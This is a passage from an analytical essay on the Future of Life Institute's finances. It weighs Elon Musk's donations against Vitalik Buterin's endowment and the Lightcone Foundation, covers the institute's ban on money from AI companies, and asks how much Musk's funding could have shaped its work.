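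Fortune reported in 2022 that several recipients said their main contact at the Musk Foundation had been Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player turned philanthropist who was active in effective altruism. The magazine saw few obvious signs that the movement had affected Musk's giving, but the institute worked on two of the movement's top priorities, AI and biotechnology. There is no direct evidence that Kurganov recommended the gift, but if he did, people worried about the risks of these technologies influenced Musk's foundation, rather than the reverse.

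The Future of Life Institute's accounts make it unlikely that Musk gave more without an announcement in most later years, because they show an upper limit on what he could have contributed. The best sources are the institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Contributions from all donors | Main source | Most that Musk could have given |
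|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $21,898 | Not named | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | Donated investments worth $4,250,000, donor not named | Uncertain |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | Donated investments worth $21,050,000, probably from the endowment | About $87,000 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | The Lightcone Foundation, a related organization | $36,821 |

The 2024 figure relies partly on an earlier version of the finances page, where the Future of Life Institute reported $85,000 in income from individual and new donors that year and said its endowment had covered the rest of its spending. The donated investments almost exactly equal the rest of that year's contributions.

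The only year in which Musk could have made another large gift is 2023. The investments donated that year probably came from the same source as those donated in 2024, since the pattern is so similar, and no evidence suggests that the source was Musk. The Musk Foundation's tax returns would show whether he gave again. Until someone finds a later gift in them, 2021 is the best estimate for the year of his last one.

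### Buterin's gift and the institute's finances in 2025

Musk's two donations total $14 million, about 2 percent of the value of Buterin's. Press reports made the gap look much smaller. VICE World News credited Buterin with $25 million, which was only the amount the institute had announced for a grant program with his money. Musk's total is more than half of that figure.

The $665 million was a valuation of cryptocurrency, and the institute ended up with less than that to spend. Its net assets were $537 million at the start of 2022. During the year it lost $151 million on investments and gave $373 million to other charities, which left it with less than $12 million.

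Much of the money, however, went to a foundation that funds the institute. Kindora lists a grant of $162,587,667 from the institute to establish the Lightcone Foundation. The website dates it to 2025, but this must be a mistake, because the institute's audited accounts show only $26.7 million in grants that year. The grant would fit within the 2022 total of $373 million. Lightcone gave the institute $45,197,838 in 2025, about 99 percent of the institute's revenue. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, also names Lightcone as the only large donor and describes the gift as unrestricted.

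The institute's current funding therefore almost certainly comes from Buterin through Lightcone, a foundation the institute set up itself, although the accounts do not rule out other donors to Lightcone. Readers of the German register could now make a mistake like the one reporters made with the European register in 2023, because the German one lists Lightcone and not Buterin.

This money funded the institute's spending of $46,191,762 in 2025, about two thousand times what it spent in 2014. More than half went to grants, $5.8 million to media and outreach, and $5 million to personnel. All of Musk's known donations together would have covered less than four months of spending at that rate.

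Buterin's donation also differed from Musk's first one in its terms. The $10 million was for a research program, and Musk limited how fast the institute could spend part of it. The institute calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In its FAQs, it says the gift "guarantees our independence".

The endowment protects the institute from donors who threaten to stop giving, and it removed any financial need to please Musk. But the institute's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board, so the institute now depends on money that its own leaders help to control. Outside donors have very little power over it, and could hardly punish another mistake like the Swedish letter by withdrawing their support.

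### The policy on money from AI companies

On its finances page, the institute rules out donations "from Big Tech, or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence," and adds that this "includes Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any other AI company." The institute doesn't accept money from governments either.

The earlier version of the page had the same rule but named no companies. The institute must have added the names in 2026, since SpaceX did not acquire xAI until that February. It evidently wanted readers to know that it was refusing money from Musk's business in particular. By then it had also received OpenAI's subpoena, which may have been one reason it was so explicit.

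The rule covers companies, but both of Musk's known gifts came from him or his private foundation, so the wording would not stop the institute from accepting a third. An owner's personal money could create much the same conflict of interest as his company's, so a critic could reasonably ask the institute to extend the rule to people who control AI companies. The institute might answer that it has not needed to, because there is no sign that Musk has offered anything since 2021.

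### How much Musk's money can explain

A donor can influence an organization without giving it orders. Its staff know what he cares about and may avoid proposing projects he would dislike or publishing criticism that would annoy him, perhaps without noticing. Tegmark's assurances that Musk did not choose grants or draft letters are credible, but they do not rule out this kind of influence.

Suspicion about the institute's independence is most reasonable for 2015 to 2018. The institute had almost no money before Musk's pledge, and his gift was probably its largest source of income while the first grants were running. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020. Musk also sat on the advisory board throughout this period, and the institute used his name to attract attention. If he had publicly broken with the institute in 2016, it would have been in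 serious trouble.

It is much harder to identify something that the institute did because of Musk. Even its concentration on AI, the obvious candidate, was not his idea. The institute's original mission statement covered new technologies in general, but by Tegmark's account the founders had settled on AI safety months before he contacted Musk, and the op-ed on superintelligence that Tegmark co-wrote that spring supports this. Musk's money did allow them to do far more about AI, which surely affected how the institute grew.

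Some evidence also suggests that the institute was willing to displease Musk. In 2015, while it was giving away his money, it campaigned against the *Terminator* imagery he had used on television the year before. This was a mild disagreement about publicity, and he may not have minded. Its later actions were much less friendly. It gave Musk's company xAI failing grades in its safety index, called for a ban on the superintelligence he is trying to build, and named xAI among the companies whose money it refuses. Defenders of the institute can fairly cite these actions as reason to doubt that Musk has much influence over it.

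Critics can fairly reply that all of this happened after Musk's last known gift, so it does not show that the institute would have criticized him while he was funding it. His AI company, xAI, did not exist until 2023, so the institute never had to grade it while depending on his money.

The pause letter has attracted the most suspicion, but Musk's money is a poor explanation for it. The institute published the letter nearly two years after Buterin's gift, when it had no financial reason to do Musk a favor. The request also matched fears its founders had held since 2014. Musk's fame is a more plausible source of influence, because his signature helped put the letter in headlines around the world. The institute may have been reluctant to lose a supporter who could attract that attention, even when it no longer needed his donations. That reluctance can't be measured from the institute's accounts,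 and it would be a reason to keep him as an adviser, not evidence that he decided what the institute asked for.

Musk's most lasting influence on the institute may have been indirect. His $10 million gave a group of volunteers a grant program and a reputation among AI researchers, without which Buterin might never have considered giving the institute hundreds of millions. Buterin might also have found it through its other work or through people he knew. If the 2015 gift did help attract Buterin's, Musk's money contributed to the endowment that let the institute operate without further funding from him.
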